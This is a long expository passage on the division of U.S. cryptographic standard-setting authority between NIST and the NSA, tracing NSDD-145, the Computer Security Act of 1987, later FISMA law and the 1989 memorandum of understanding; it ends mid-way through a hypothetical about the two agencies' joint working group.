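# The division of cryptographic authority between NIST and the NSA, and its bearing on the testing of frontier AI

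## Two agencies and two kinds of government computer system

In the United States, two agencies decide how the federal government encrypts its data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce, writes the standards for ordinary government computers, such as those holding tax and benefit records. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, collects foreign communications and protects government ones. It sets the rules for classified systems and for those that run weapons, military command or intelligence work, and it advises NIST on the rest. Congress established much of this division in the Computer Security Act of 1987, and people have disputed ever since how far the NSA's advice binds NIST. Between 2024 and 2026, the government also divided between the two agencies the work of testing frontier AI models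 (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) for national security risks.

### Algorithms and standards

A cryptographic algorithm is an exact mathematical procedure for protecting data. An encryption algorithm takes a message and a key, which is a secret number, and produces text that looks like noise. Anyone with the right key can recover the message. An attacker without it can try every possible key, but a key of *n* binary digits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra digit doubles the work. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is the maximum number an attacker would have to try. A flaw in the algorithm may allow a faster attack, and cryptographers spend much of their time looking for such flaws.

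A digital signature algorithm lets a reader check who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it since. A random bit generator produces the unpredictable digits that software uses to make keys. An adversary who can predict the generator's output can defeat most or all of the encryption on the system. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, made this point in an assessment that NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a panel of outside advisers, published with its *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

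A cryptographic standard describes an algorithm so completely that two companies can build it independently and get the same result from the same key and message. It specifies the length of the key, the order of the steps and any constants. Without that agreement, a bank's server could not read what a customer's phone sends it. But a shared standard also gives every attacker the same target. When outside reviewers raised this with NIST in 2014, its staff answered that common choices let products work together and give users something that experts have already examined. They also conceded that a standard can remain in use long after NIST withdraws it, which makes a mistake more damaging.

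### The agencies and their resources

Cryptography is a small part of the work of NIST, which was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. Its Computer Security Division dates to 1972, according to the National Academies' *Computer Security Division* (2018). In 2014 the chairman of the Visiting Committee called what the committee was asking of NIST "mission impossible" and said the agency also had to calibrate torque wrenches for helicopters, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA*.

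NIST's early budgets for computer security were small. According to *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, a 1994 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, NIST had $1.0 million in appropriations and 17 full-time staff for all of its computer security work, including cryptography, in fiscal year 1988. The next year, after the Computer Security Act, it had $2.7 million and 33 staff, and for 1995 the report lists $4.5 million and an estimated 38 staff. From 1990, NIST also received money from other agencies, which made up 30 to 40 percent of the total. Most of it came from the Defense Department, the NSA's parent department, which therefore funded a fair part of the civilian work.

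NIST has grown since, though unevenly. For 2016 it requested another $7 million and ten more staff for cryptography and privacy, partly to keep its cryptographic capabilities "independent". By 2018 the Computer Security Division had a budget of $32.5 million, but this also paid for work on risk management, access control and software testing, and one of its cryptography projects had five staff members, all part-time. The whole Information Technology Laboratory, which includes the division, later lost about 89 people in a year, leaving 289, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). These figures cover different units, and none is for cryptographers alone, so they show only a rough direction.

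No comparable official figure is public for the NSA. FCW, a trade publication on government technology, wrote of "an army of cryptographers", a vague but probably fair description. By OTA's account, the federal government was almost the only source of encryption know-how from the First World War until the mid-1970s. University and commercial research has since eroded that near-monopoly, but a gap in expertise between the two agencies remains. In the mid-2000s, for example, when NIST was writing a standard for random bit generators, it had no specialist on staff in elliptic curves, the branch of mathematics behind one of the candidates. The NSA had many, and Felten concluded that NIST deferred to the NSA for that reason.

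The agencies differ just as much in what they publish. NIST circulates drafts, takes comments and publishes the final algorithm for anyone to use. The NSA has traditionally worked in secret. Representative Jack Brooks complained of its "propensity and a tendency to classify everything" in testimony recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). Even the 1990 presidential directive that set out the NSA's computer security duties was classified. The NSA did publish some things, including a catalog of security products it had evaluated, and today it also publishes a list of approved public algorithms. But it could keep its own ciphers secret. The public could not inspect Skipjack, an encryption algorithm that the NSA developed in the 1980s, and manufacturers could build it only into tamper-resistant chips.

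### What a FIPS is and who must follow it

NIST's most formal product is the Federal Information Processing Standard, or FIPS. NIST develops one when industry has no acceptable standard for something the government needs, and the Secretary of Commerce approves it. According to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, a FIPS is not always mandatory, and each one contains a section on where it applies. Federal agencies, their contractors, and the state agencies that run federal programs such as Medicaid and unemployment insurance must follow a mandatory FIPS. Agencies could get waivers until Congress ended them with the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002. No FIPS applies to national security systems, and private firms with no government business don't have to follow any. NIST also issues less formal guidelines called Special Publications, which people in the field, including Felten, often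 call standards too.

One of these standards, FIPS 140, governs the testing of cryptographic products. A laboratory tests the hardware or software that does the encrypting, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart validate the result. When an agency has decided that data needs encryption, NIST considers it unprotected plain text unless the cryptography has been validated.

### Sorting information and sorting systems

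Classified information is information that an executive order or an act of Congress allows officials to keep secret in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. Much other government information, such as medical claims, tax returns and payment files, is unclassified but would still do harm in the wrong hands. In 1987 the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology called this "sensitive information," which its bill defined as unclassified information whose loss, misuse or alteration could hurt the national interest, the conduct of federal programs or the privacy of individuals. The remaining information, such as published statistics, needs no secrecy but should still be protected from tampering.

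Few people doubted that the NSA should protect classified information. The dispute was over the middle category, sensitive unclassified information. A 1984 presidential directive had extended the agency's role to cover it, and Congress wrote the 1987 act partly in response.

That fight ended with authority divided by type of system rather than type of information. A national security system is, roughly, a government computer or network that holds classified information or that serves intelligence, codemaking and codebreaking, military command or weapons. *Computer Security Roles of NIST and NSA* (NIST, 1991), a bulletin for other agencies, explains the arrangement and notes an exception for routine administrative and business uses. The NSA is therefore responsible for the guidance computer in a missile even if nothing on it is classified, while NIST is responsible for an unclassified payroll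 system on the same base.

The two sides overlap. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which sets the current policy, makes the director of the NSA the "cryptologic authority" for national security systems. It also makes NIST's standards the minimum for those systems unless the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that issues binding policy for them, decides otherwise. The committee has its own policy for commercial cryptography, but in other areas much of NIST's work applies to national security systems by default.

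### The NSA's two missions

The NSA's job is both to break into foreign communications and to secure American ones. These tasks are often compatible, since an agency that knows how to break codes also knows what makes one strong. They conflict when Americans and the NSA's foreign targets use the same algorithm because, as OTA observed in 1994, a safeguard that protects American files from foreign spies can also prevent American intelligence agencies from reading foreign files.

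Felten worked through a hypothetical case about elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects defined by a few numbers. Many signature algorithms depend on one, and people who follow NIST's signature standard generally take theirs from a list of fifteen that the NSA generated. To generate a curve, the NSA had to choose a starting number, or seed, and feed it through a public formula that scrambles the seed so thoroughly that nobody can aim for a particular curve.

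Suppose the agency's mathematicians discover that one in every million curves that everyone believes to be strong is weak. They could tell NIST, which would screen out the weak ones. American banks and agencies would be safer, and so would the foreign ministries whose messages the NSA would like to read. Or they could keep quiet, try seeds until one produced a weak curve, which would take about a million attempts, and give that seed to NIST. The NSA could then secretly defeat the standard, but once a mathematician working for somebody else made the same discovery, every user would be exposed to that party too.

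Felten had no evidence that the NSA ever knew of such curves. NIST's staff added that, as of 2014, outside researchers had found no class of weak curves large enough to make the trick practical. The incentive is still real, though, and the NSA's record is mixed. It suggested the change that turned SHA-0, an early NIST algorithm for computing a file's digital fingerprint, into the stronger SHA-1. But documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden describe a program to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and to influence standards.

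NIST also has more than one interest to consider. Its deputy director, Raymond Kammer, told a Senate subcommittee in 1994 that anyone who develops cryptographic standards has to weigh the needs of users against the often competing wish of police and intelligence agencies to go on monitoring communications. Unlike the NSA, NIST does no eavesdropping of its own, so it gains nothing directly from a weak standard.

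### Why the author matters outside government

The National Academies found in 2018 that virtually every significant commercial use of encryption in a laptop, cell phone or cash machine implements NIST's cryptographic standards, although a FIPS is formally an internal rule for federal offices. This is partly because a company that wants to sell encryption to federal agencies has to build what NIST has specified and get it through validation, which took an average of 348 days in a recent sample of 30 cases that CyberScoop reported. The company then has little reason to maintain a second design for other customers. By 2018, 497 companies had gained validation for products using the Advanced Encryption Standard, NIST's main encryption algorithm.

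Industry bodies then copy the requirement. For example, the council that sets security rules for payment cards requires compliance with FIPS 140-2, so a standard for government offices also governs equipment that handles card payments.

The government benefits from this spread too. Felten argued that if the rest of the world used different algorithms, federal agencies could no longer buy ordinary commercial products and would struggle to exchange data with anyone outside government. But NIST cannot make any private company, American or foreign, adopt its standards. Matthew Scholl, a NIST computer security official, told FCW for *NIST is looking for a few good cryptographers* (2016) that "the only currency we have is that people trust us". A buyer in Brazil or Germany who suspects that an eavesdropping agency influenced a standard has good reason to look elsewhere, even if the suspicion is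 wrong. This is why people with no connection to the American government have taken an interest in who writes technical documents for federal offices.

The law requires NIST to consult the NSA but leaves the decision to NIST. In practice, the line between advising and deciding can be unclear. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told a House subcommittee on behalf of Congress's auditors that an agreement between the two agencies seemed to give the NSA more than a consultative role. An agency can also keep its full legal authority but in effect lose the decision if nobody on its staff can challenge the advice. For this reason, NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology wrote that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted". The roles are reversed for national security systems,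 where the NSA has a seat on the governing committee and the Secretary of Commerce may only recommend an adviser to its members.

Outsiders have often been unable to tell which of these things happened. NIST acknowledged in 2014 that the public record did not include all of the NSA's comments on draft standards, and said it would start requiring credit for every NSA contribution. When the reviewers that year asked for the correspondence between the two agencies, the NSA had to clear it first, and NIST could only ask the NSA to hurry. So the questions for each disputed standard, and later for the testing of AI models, are who made the decision, who had only a right to be consulted, and how much of this anyone outside the two agencies could check.

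## The Computer Security Act of 1987 and the laws that followed it

### The directive of 1984

Congress passed the Computer Security Act largely to undo National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which President Reagan had signed on September 17, 1984. Until then the NSA had protected classified information, while NIST, still called the National Bureau of Standards, wrote computer standards for civilian agencies. The directive put both jobs under one structure in which defense officials held the main working posts.

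The White House directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) put a steering group of cabinet-level officials at the top, with the president's national security adviser as chairman. Below it, a committee of 22 voting members wrote operating policy. An assistant secretary of defense chaired the committee, and the NSA supplied its permanent staff. The Secretary of Defense carried out the policies, and the director of the NSA acted for the secretary as National Manager.

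The National Manager could "review and approve all standards" for the security of telecommunications and computer systems. NIST could still issue FIPS on computer security, but only those that the steering group approved, so it lost the final decision on its own standards.

The directive had limits. It covered unclassified information only if losing it "could adversely affect the national security interest," and the NSA could not examine another agency's facilities without the consent of that agency's head. But nobody had defined the national security interest. Reed (1985), in *Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145 on Civil Agencies*, told a House subcommittee on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the phrase could cover the Transportation Department's records on hazardous materials, the aviation agency's flight safety data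 and the Federal Reserve's information on monetary policy. Reed also counted ten of the committee's 22 members as coming from the Defense Department. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology counted twelve from defense and intelligence agencies combined.

The NSA had sought this role. An assistant to the agency's director wrote in an internal memo that the NSA had "engineered" the directive. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, later obtained the memo. Accounts differ on how much say the civilian agencies had. Richard Kusserow, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, told Congress that he hadn't seen the directive and had no input. A Treasury official who worked on it answered that the drafters had invited every agency to their meetings during a review that lasted nearly a year. Representative Dan Glickman of Kansas objected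 that the White House could avoid congressional oversight, and the public notice normally required before an agency writes a regulation, by calling the same document a national security directive.

### The 1986 policy on "sensitive" information

In September 1985 Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who chaired the committee, assured Congress that NSDD-145 was directed only at information affecting national security. On October 29, 1986, the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy that went well beyond that limit.

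Poindexter (1986), in *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications*, defined sensitive but unclassified information as information whose loss, misuse or disclosure could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests." Those interests included economic, human, financial, industrial, agricultural, technological and law enforcement information, and the list was explicitly open-ended. Raymond Kammer, NIST's deputy director, complained that the definition covered every kind of data anyone would spend money on.

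The rest of the policy was milder than its definition of sensitive information. The head of each agency decided which of its information was sensitive, and the NSA's director was to help assess threats when an agency asked. Poindexter's text applied to federal agencies and their contractors, so the Electronic Privacy Information Center has overstated the policy's reach in describing it as extending the NSA's authority to non-government computers.

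Companies that sold information still had reason to worry. NSDD-145 itself directed the committee to identify private systems holding sensitive data and to encourage their owners to protect them. According to the House committee, some federal officials had also shown interest in restricting or monitoring the use of LEXIS and NEXIS, two commercial databases of legal and news material. Jack Simpson, the president of Mead Data Central, which sold both, told Congress that unclassified information does not become more important just because it is in a computer.

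Frank Carlucci, Poindexter's successor, withdrew the policy on March 16, 1987, after negotiating with the House committees working on the Computer Security Act. NSDD-145 remained in force, so the NSA kept its power over civilian standards.

### The arguments in Congress

The NSA's supporters could point to the poor state of civilian computer security. In 1985 GAO surveyed 25 systems in 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable to abuse, fraud and error. Only five had at least some physical, technical and administrative protection, and staff were adequately trained on only two. GAO then looked at nine systems that civilian agencies were still developing and found that eight of the nine agencies had done no risk analysis. NIST had been responsible for computer security standards throughout this period. Despite the doubts about its scope, Reed called NSDD-145 a positive step.

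Latham and Lieutenant General William Odom, the NSA's director, argued that the NSA already had the expertise to fix this. Odom said a second program at NIST would "essentially build a duplication," with one agency securing civilian computers and another securing military ones. Kammer supported the bill but conceded that the NSA had technical skills NIST lacked and was unlikely to acquire. David Pronko, whose company sold encryption devices to military and private customers, said the NSA was more methodical and NIST took "more of a laissez faire approach."

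The cost of duplication looks small beside federal spending on data processing, which exceeded $15 billion at the time. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost NIST $4 million to $5 million a year. Training and planning at other agencies would cost more, but agencies needed both regardless of who wrote the standards. The argument about expertise was harder to answer, and Congress made it harder still by giving NIST only $2.7 million for computer security in 1989, little more than half the estimate.

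Opponents of NSDD-145 mostly accepted that the NSA knew more, but they objected to military control of civilian information. Socolar (1987), in *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, told another House subcommittee on GAO's behalf that the Defense Department's staff and experience would be valuable and that NIST would need significant strengthening. But deciding what is sensitive means weighing secrecy against open government, commerce and technological progress, and Socolar doubted that a structure dominated by the Defense Department and the NSA would weigh all of these properly. He called the resulting degree of military control "worrisome." Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union added that the NSA had no public charter, so citizens would have no way to overturn its decisions.

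NSDD-145 also created a legal problem, because Congress had already given responsibility for federal computer policy to the Commerce Department and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president. An agency could now receive conflicting instructions from two authorities, and a GAO lawyer told the subcommittee that nobody could say with any certainty which it should follow. Kammer testified that no such conflict had yet arisen. Bankers had a more immediate complaint, because the NSA had announced that it would stop certifying the encryption standard they used to transfer funds.

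Some of these criticisms applied to the bill too. It also used the word "sensitive," and defined it to include anything whose misuse could adversely affect "the national interest." The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers supported the bill but thought the definition too broad. Socolar warned that once an agency labeled a file sensitive, people would find it harder to obtain, whether the NSA or NIST wrote the rules.

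### How the bill passed

Glickman's first version, introduced in 1985, dealt mainly with training federal employees. Another House committee, Government Operations, then turned it into a civilian alternative to NSDD-145. The NSA opposed the bill, and according to an internal CIA memo, *Update on Computer Security Legislation* (1986), the NSA's strategy was to delay "in the hope that time will run out." OMB discouraged the CIA from seeking an exemption for its own computers, because a bill more acceptable to the intelligence agencies would be harder for the administration to oppose. Late in 1986 the House voted on the bill under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the bill fell short.

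Glickman introduced a new version, H.R. 145, in January 1987. This time the administration negotiated. In a letter of May 12, OMB's director, James Miller, offered support if NIST would use the NSA's technical guidelines where they suited civilian agencies. NIST could treat the guidelines as advisory, and the Commerce Department could depart from them. In return, an agency that thought a civilian standard would damage national security could ask the president to review it. Eight days later, the committee approved an amended bill that closely matched these terms.

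The administration announced its support for the bill on June 9 in Reagan's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1987), and the House passed it on June 22. The Senate followed on December 21, and Reagan signed the Computer Security Act of 1987 into law on January 8, 1988.

### What the Act provided

The Act made NIST responsible for writing rules for the "cost-effective" protection of sensitive information on federal computers. The enacted text never mentions cryptography, so NIST's authority over encryption comes from its general authority over security. Congress wrote no separate rule for encryption, the subject the NSA knew best and the one where its conflict of interest was greatest.

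#### The NSA's advice

The Act requires NIST to consider the NSA's technical guidelines for computer security, but NIST alone judges whether they fit. It "shall draw upon" them only "to the extent that" it determines they are consistent with the requirements for protecting sensitive information. The House committee explained in its report that NIST would treat the guidelines as advisory and could write a different standard if civilian agencies needed one. People often summarize the relationship between the agencies with the words "where appropriate," which come from the Act's earlier statement of purpose. That statement describes NIST as drawing on the NSA's technical advice and assistance, but the operative duty is in the later section on the guidelines.

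Another clause of the Act somewhat favored the NSA. It authorized NIST to coordinate closely with the NSA and other agencies so that its standards would be, "to the maximum extent feasible," compatible with the standards for classified information, which the NSA had a large role in setting. The clause gave the NSA no veto, but an NSA official who wanted a civilian standard changed could credibly appeal to compatibility even where NIST disagreed on the merits. The agencies' 1989 memorandum on how to carry out the Act soon reopened the question of the NSA's influence over civilian standards.

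#### Binding standards and the president's veto

Under the Act, NIST submitted its standards to the Secretary of Commerce and recommended how far they should be mandatory. The secretary could then make them "compulsory and binding" on federal agencies, though any agency could adopt stricter rules. The secretary could also waive a standard that would hurt an agency's mission or cost it too much, but Congress later abolished this waiver power.

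The president could disapprove or modify a standard in the public interest but could not delegate that power, and the administration had to notify two congressional committees promptly and publish the decision in the Federal Register. NSDD-145 had let the NSA's director block a standard out of public view. Under the Act, a director who failed to persuade NIST or the Secretary of Commerce needed the president to overrule them personally and in public.

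However, this protects NIST only when the two agencies disagree openly. If the NSA persuades NIST's staff while they are drafting, there is nothing for a president to veto and nothing to publish.

#### Outside advice and security plans

Congress also created a Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board. The Secretary of Commerce appointed its chairman and twelve members. Four members came from the computer and telecommunications industry, four were outside experts who did not work for equipment makers, and four were federal officials, at least one of them from the NSA. The board could identify problems and advise NIST and the secretary, but it could not block a standard. It reported to Congress, OMB and the NSA's director.

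Each agency had six months to identify its systems containing sensitive information and a year to write a security plan for them. It had to send copies of the plan to NIST and the NSA for advice and comment, and OMB could disapprove it. But Congress didn't give anyone an effective way to make agencies carry out their plans. Lynn McNulty, a former NIST official by then working for the encryption company RSA Data Security, called the law a "toothless tiger" for this reason in Nextgov's *Panel plans to beef up Computer Security Act* (1997).

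The Act's last section addressed one of Socolar's concerns by stating that nothing in the Act allows an agency to withhold information that people could otherwise obtain under the Freedom of Information Act, or to control privately owned or public information. The committee had LEXIS and NEXIS in mind. Congress did not adopt Socolar's suggestion to require agencies to give public notice before designating a system as sensitive.

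#### The Warner Amendment

The Act excluded two groups of systems from NIST's security standards. The first consisted of systems that agencies protect at all times under the rules for classified information. The second consisted of certain military and intelligence systems covered by the Warner Amendment of 1981. That amendment was originally about purchasing and had little to do with encryption. The Brooks Act of 1965 had put federal computer purchases under central civilian control, and the amendment exempted the Defense Department from that control when it bought these systems.

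The amendment covers systems involved in intelligence, in cryptologic work related to national security, or in the command and control of military forces. It also covers equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, and systems critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions, except those for routine administrative and business uses. Congress adopted this list in 1987 by citing the section of the code that contained it, so a distinction written for government purchasing came to determine whose encryption standards a system has to follow.

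Under the Warner Amendment, a system can be exempt even if everything on it is unclassified. The House committee was therefore not quite right when it wrote that the Act would confine the NSDD-145 committee to classified systems. A staff summary attached to the CIA memo correctly described the exemption in the earlier bill as covering the listed systems "both classified and unclassified." The Act ended the NSA's authority over ordinary civilian systems but left a good deal of unclassified military computing outside NIST's reach. In 1990 the White House replaced NSDD-145 with a directive that confined the National Manager to national security systems.

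### What survives in current law

Congress has since rewritten almost all of these provisions, mainly through the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, both known as FISMA. The two acts' provisions are now in several titles of the United States Code.

| Subject | Act of 1987 | Current law | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's task | Standards for sensitive information in federal systems | Standards for all federal information systems except national security systems | 15 U.S.C. 278g-3 |
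| The NSA's advice | NIST draws on NSA guidelines that it finds suitable | NIST consults the NSA, other agencies and the private sector | 15 U.S.C. 278g-3 |
| Binding force | The Secretary of Commerce may make standards binding | The same, but minimum security requirements must be binding | 40 U.S.C. 11331 |
| President's veto | Personal and public | Personal and public | 40 U.S.C. 11331 |
| Supervision of agencies | OMB may disapprove security plans | OMB oversees policy; the Department of Homeland Security issues binding operational directives | 44 U.S.C. 3553 |
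| Excluded systems | Warner Amendment systems and classified systems | National security systems, defined in nearly the same words | 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6) |

Since 2002, the application of NIST's standards has not depended on whether information is "sensitive," the category that caused the fight in the 1980s. Agencies instead sort their information and systems by how much harm a breach would do, and protect them accordingly.

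The wording on the NSA has changed in NIST's favor, though this does not narrow the gap in expertise between the two agencies. NIST no longer has a specific duty to draw on NSA guidelines, but it must consult a list of agencies including the NSA, OMB, the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and GAO. Compatibility is still a concern, since the consultation is partly meant to make NIST's standards "complementary" with those for national security systems. NIST must also let the public comment on proposed standards.

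The 2014 law gave the Department of Homeland Security power to order civilian agencies to fix particular security problems, but the department's directives may not conflict with NIST's standards. Most of the department's powers, and OMB's, do not extend to national security systems. OMB must still coordinate the development of NIST's standards with the agencies that run such systems, including the NSA.

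Congress wrote little about the standards for national security systems. Under 40 U.S.C. 11331, they are to be developed and enforced "as otherwise authorized by law and as directed by the President." The NSA's authority over these systems therefore rests mainly on presidential directives, and a president can enlarge or reduce it by signing a new one. NIST's authority over civilian standards rests on a statute, which only Congress can change, so a president cannot lawfully use a directive to take those standards away from NIST, as NSDD-145 in effect did.

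### Where the line falls

Everything now depends on whether a system is a national security system. The definition in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6) covers any information system that a federal agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organization runs for it, if the system meets at least one of six tests. Its function, operation or use:

- involves intelligence activities;
- involves cryptologic activities related to national security;
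- involves military command and control;
- involves equipment built into a weapon or weapons system as an integral part; or
- is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions, unless the system is for routine administrative and business applications, "including payroll, finance, logistics, and personnel management."

The sixth test is whether the agency protects the system at all times using procedures for classified information. The five tests on the list come almost word for word from the Warner Amendment.

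A computer that aims an air-defense battery, like one that guides a missile, is an integral part of a weapon, so it is a national security system regardless of the data it holds.

NIST's standards apply to the Defense Department's payroll system for soldiers. Congress named payroll in the exception, so the system can't be exempted from those standards on the grounds that an army must be paid to keep fighting and payroll is therefore critical to military missions. If a breach of the system would have a debilitating effect on the department's mission, the Secretary of Defense exercises OMB's main oversight powers over its security, but NIST still writes the standards.

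The exception also applies only to the test about critical missions. An intelligence agency's payroll system that lists undercover officers, for example, is still a national security system if the agency always runs it under the rules for classified information.

A State Department network that carries secret cables has no connection with weapons and belongs to a civilian department, but it qualifies because the department protects it under the rules for classified material. The words "at all times" matter for systems that handle secret material on some days and ordinary material on others. The House committee explained in 1987 that such a system falls outside NIST's standards if its operator keeps it under the classified rules throughout, because the committee did not want to impose a second, weaker set of rules for the unclassified work.

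The fourth case, an army database that tracks ammunition, is harder to classify. In peacetime a depot uses it to decide when to reorder, which is plainly routine logistics. In a war, officers use the same database to decide which units receive shells that night. That use could count as command and control, to which the exception for routine business does not apply, or as a mission-critical use that is no longer routine. It could also still be logistics, carried on under pressure. The text supports any of these readings, and the best answer probably depends on whether the database only reports stocks or is part of the system through which commanders issue orders.

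The agency that owns a system initially decides whether it is a national security system. Congress told NIST to work with the Defense Department, including the NSA, on guidelines for identifying these systems. NIST published them in 2003 with a checklist that follows the definition, and a single "yes" puts a system in the category. The NSA therefore helped write the test that separates its authority from NIST's, but FISMA gives neither agency the power to overrule the owner's answer. The owner also has some control over the facts. If the army properly classifies the ammunition records and from then on runs the database under the rules for classified information, the database becomes a national security system whether or not it counts as logistics.

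## The 1989 memorandum of understanding and its 2010 successor

Fourteen months after the Computer Security Act became law, the heads of NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum of understanding on how to carry it out. Vice Admiral W. O. Studeman, the NSA's director, signed on March 23, 1989. Raymond Kammer, who had testified for the Act and was by then NIST's acting director, signed the next day. The Christian Science Monitor's short news item *COMMERCE DEPARTMENT TO PROTECT SENSITIVE INFORMATION* presented the agreement as a way to strengthen security on thousands of government computers. On May 4, GAO told a House subcommittee that NIST appeared to have given the NSA more than the consultative role Congress had intended.

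A memorandum of understanding is an agreement between agencies that requires neither a vote in Congress nor prior public comment. The 1989 memorandum has four parts: NIST's duties, the NSA's duties, their joint duties, and a final clause that lets either agency withdraw on six months' notice. *Applied Cryptography* (Schneier, 1996) reprints the full text.

### Clauses close to the Act

Many of the clauses repeat the Act or fill in its details.

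| Clause | The 1989 memorandum | The Act of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| I.1 | NIST appoints at least one advisory board member whom the NSA's director nominates | The Secretary of Commerce appoints the board, including at least one member from the NSA |
| I.2 | NIST draws on NSA guidelines to the extent that it finds them suitable | The same, in nearly the same words |
| I.4 | NIST writes telecommunications security standards for sensitive data, using the NSA's expertise and products "to the greatest extent possible" | NIST decides how far to use the NSA's guidelines |
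| II.4 | The NSA sets standards for Warner Amendment systems | NIST's standards do not apply to these systems |
| III.1 | The two agencies jointly review other agencies' security plans | Agencies send their plans to both for advice and comment |
| III.6 | The two agencies exchange research plans every year and updates every quarter | NIST coordinates closely with the NSA and others |

Even here the wording sometimes favors the NSA. Clause I.1 lets the NSA's director choose who fills the agency's seat on the National Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board. In 1990 the NSA chose the head of its own National Computer Security Center, according to the board's *1990 Annual Report* (1991).

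Clause I.4 matters more, because telecommunications security includes the encryption of data in transit. A NIST official can reject an NSA guideline under I.2 by finding it unsuitable, but under I.4 must use the NSA's expertise and products unless that is impossible, which is much harder to show. I.4 also covers products as well as advice. The NSA could keep the design of its products secret, so a civilian standard based on one of them might contain an algorithm that nobody outside government could examine.

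### Ratings and cryptographic advice

Clause I.3 concerns "trusted systems," computers built to enforce rules about who may read or change which files. The NSA tested commercial products against criteria known as the Orange Book and gave each one a rating. NIST promised to recognize these ratings "without requiring additional evaluation."

The clause spared manufacturers that had already gone through the NSA's tests from repeating them for civilian customers. It also helped NIST, which had little money for a second testing program. The clause did not require any civilian agency to buy a rated product.

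But the Act had given NIST the job of deciding what protection sensitive information needs, and the Defense Department wrote the Orange Book mainly for classified information. A military office worries most about spies reading its files, while a benefits office may worry more about a clerk altering them or the computer failing on the day payments are due. Socolar, who testified for GAO, warned that the clause could require NIST to defer to the NSA's standards instead of evaluating sensitive systems itself. That would further erode NIST's authority under the Act and seem inconsistent with I.2, which leaves NIST free to reject the NSA's guidelines.

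The outcome was milder than Socolar feared. In September 1990 the advisory board debated whether civilian agencies needed a modified Orange Book or no such document at all. That December, NIST and the NSA told the board that they would write a single set of federal criteria together and would not start from the Orange Book. So I.3 did not stop NIST from working with the NSA to replace the criteria behind the ratings.

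Clause I.6 is broader. Under it, NIST "will" request the NSA's assistance on "all matters related to cryptographic algorithms and cryptographic techniques," including research, development, evaluation and endorsement. In clause II.3, the NSA promises to respond to these requests.

The Act never mentions cryptography and contains nothing like I.6. On its face, the clause only requires NIST to consult the NSA, and NIST can still decide what to do with the answer. But the duty applies from the research stage, so a NIST mathematician with an idea for a new cipher has to involve the NSA long before there is a draft standard for anyone to comment on. NIST had almost no cryptographers of its own and would probably have asked for help in most cases anyway, but it could no longer choose to develop an algorithm with university researchers and leave the NSA out.

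### Research and threat assessments

Under II.2, the NSA will "conduct or initiate" research and development in trusted technology, telecommunications security, cryptographic techniques and methods of personal identification. The list of NIST's duties includes no research. Socolar said that GAO had "no quarrel" with the NSA doing this research or with NIST asking for help. But GAO was concerned that if only the NSA had research duties, NIST's own program might be narrower than Congress had intended, and the NSA would appear to have the dominant responsibility.

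The memorandum does imply that NIST will do some research, since III.6 has the two agencies exchange plans for all relevant projects. But NIST had little money for it. The advisory board put NIST's computer security budget at $2.5 million and told Congress in April 1990 that this was inadequate. The White House had supported $6.0 million for fiscal year 1990, but a House-Senate conference committee cut the increase. Congress then added $1 million for 1991. The memorandum's repeated promises to avoid duplication probably meant that the NSA usually did the work, because it had more staff and money.

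Under clause II.5, the NSA will assess the threat that hostile intelligence services pose to the systems of any federal agency, contractor or other government-sponsored body that asks. It will also give them technical assistance and recommend products that it has endorsed. Socolar could not see how this fitted with NIST's duty under the Act to determine how vulnerable sensitive information is and to devise ways of protecting it.

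A threat assessment covers who might attack and how, which an intelligence agency is well placed to know, while a vulnerability assessment covers the weaknesses of the system itself. If the NSA had only described foreign spies, it would not have been doing NIST's job, but II.5 also lets it recommend the remedy. A civilian agency could ask the NSA about a threat, receive a list of NSA-endorsed products and never speak to NIST. GAO's objection to II.5 is still weaker than its objection to the working group, because the NSA could act under the clause only when asked.

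### The Technical Working Group

Clause III.5 sets up a Technical Working Group to study issues that affect systems with sensitive or other unclassified information. NIST and the NSA each choose three of its six members, all federal employees, and other agencies can send additional representatives when needed.

The NSA's deputy director for information security and NIST's deputy director can each refer an issue to the group. The group can also raise issues itself if either official approves. The NSA can therefore put a civilian matter on the agenda without NIST's consent. The group then reports on its progress and any further analysis it plans.

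Clause III.7 of the memorandum gave the group a much larger role than exchanging views. It required the group to review, before any public disclosure, "all matters regarding technical systems security techniques to be developed" for protecting sensitive information in federal computers, to make sure that the techniques were consistent with national security.

### How a disputed standard would move through III.7

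Suppose NIST decides in early 1990 that civilian offices need a common way to encrypt the files they send one another, and its staff propose to develop a new algorithm. They are not yet allowed to announce the project. On March 1 they take it to the working group.

The three NSA members object that a good public algorithm will spread abroad and that foreign ministries now using weak encryption will adopt it. The three NIST members answer that American offices are sending medical and tax files unprotected. Both statements are true, so more technical analysis will not settle the disagreement.

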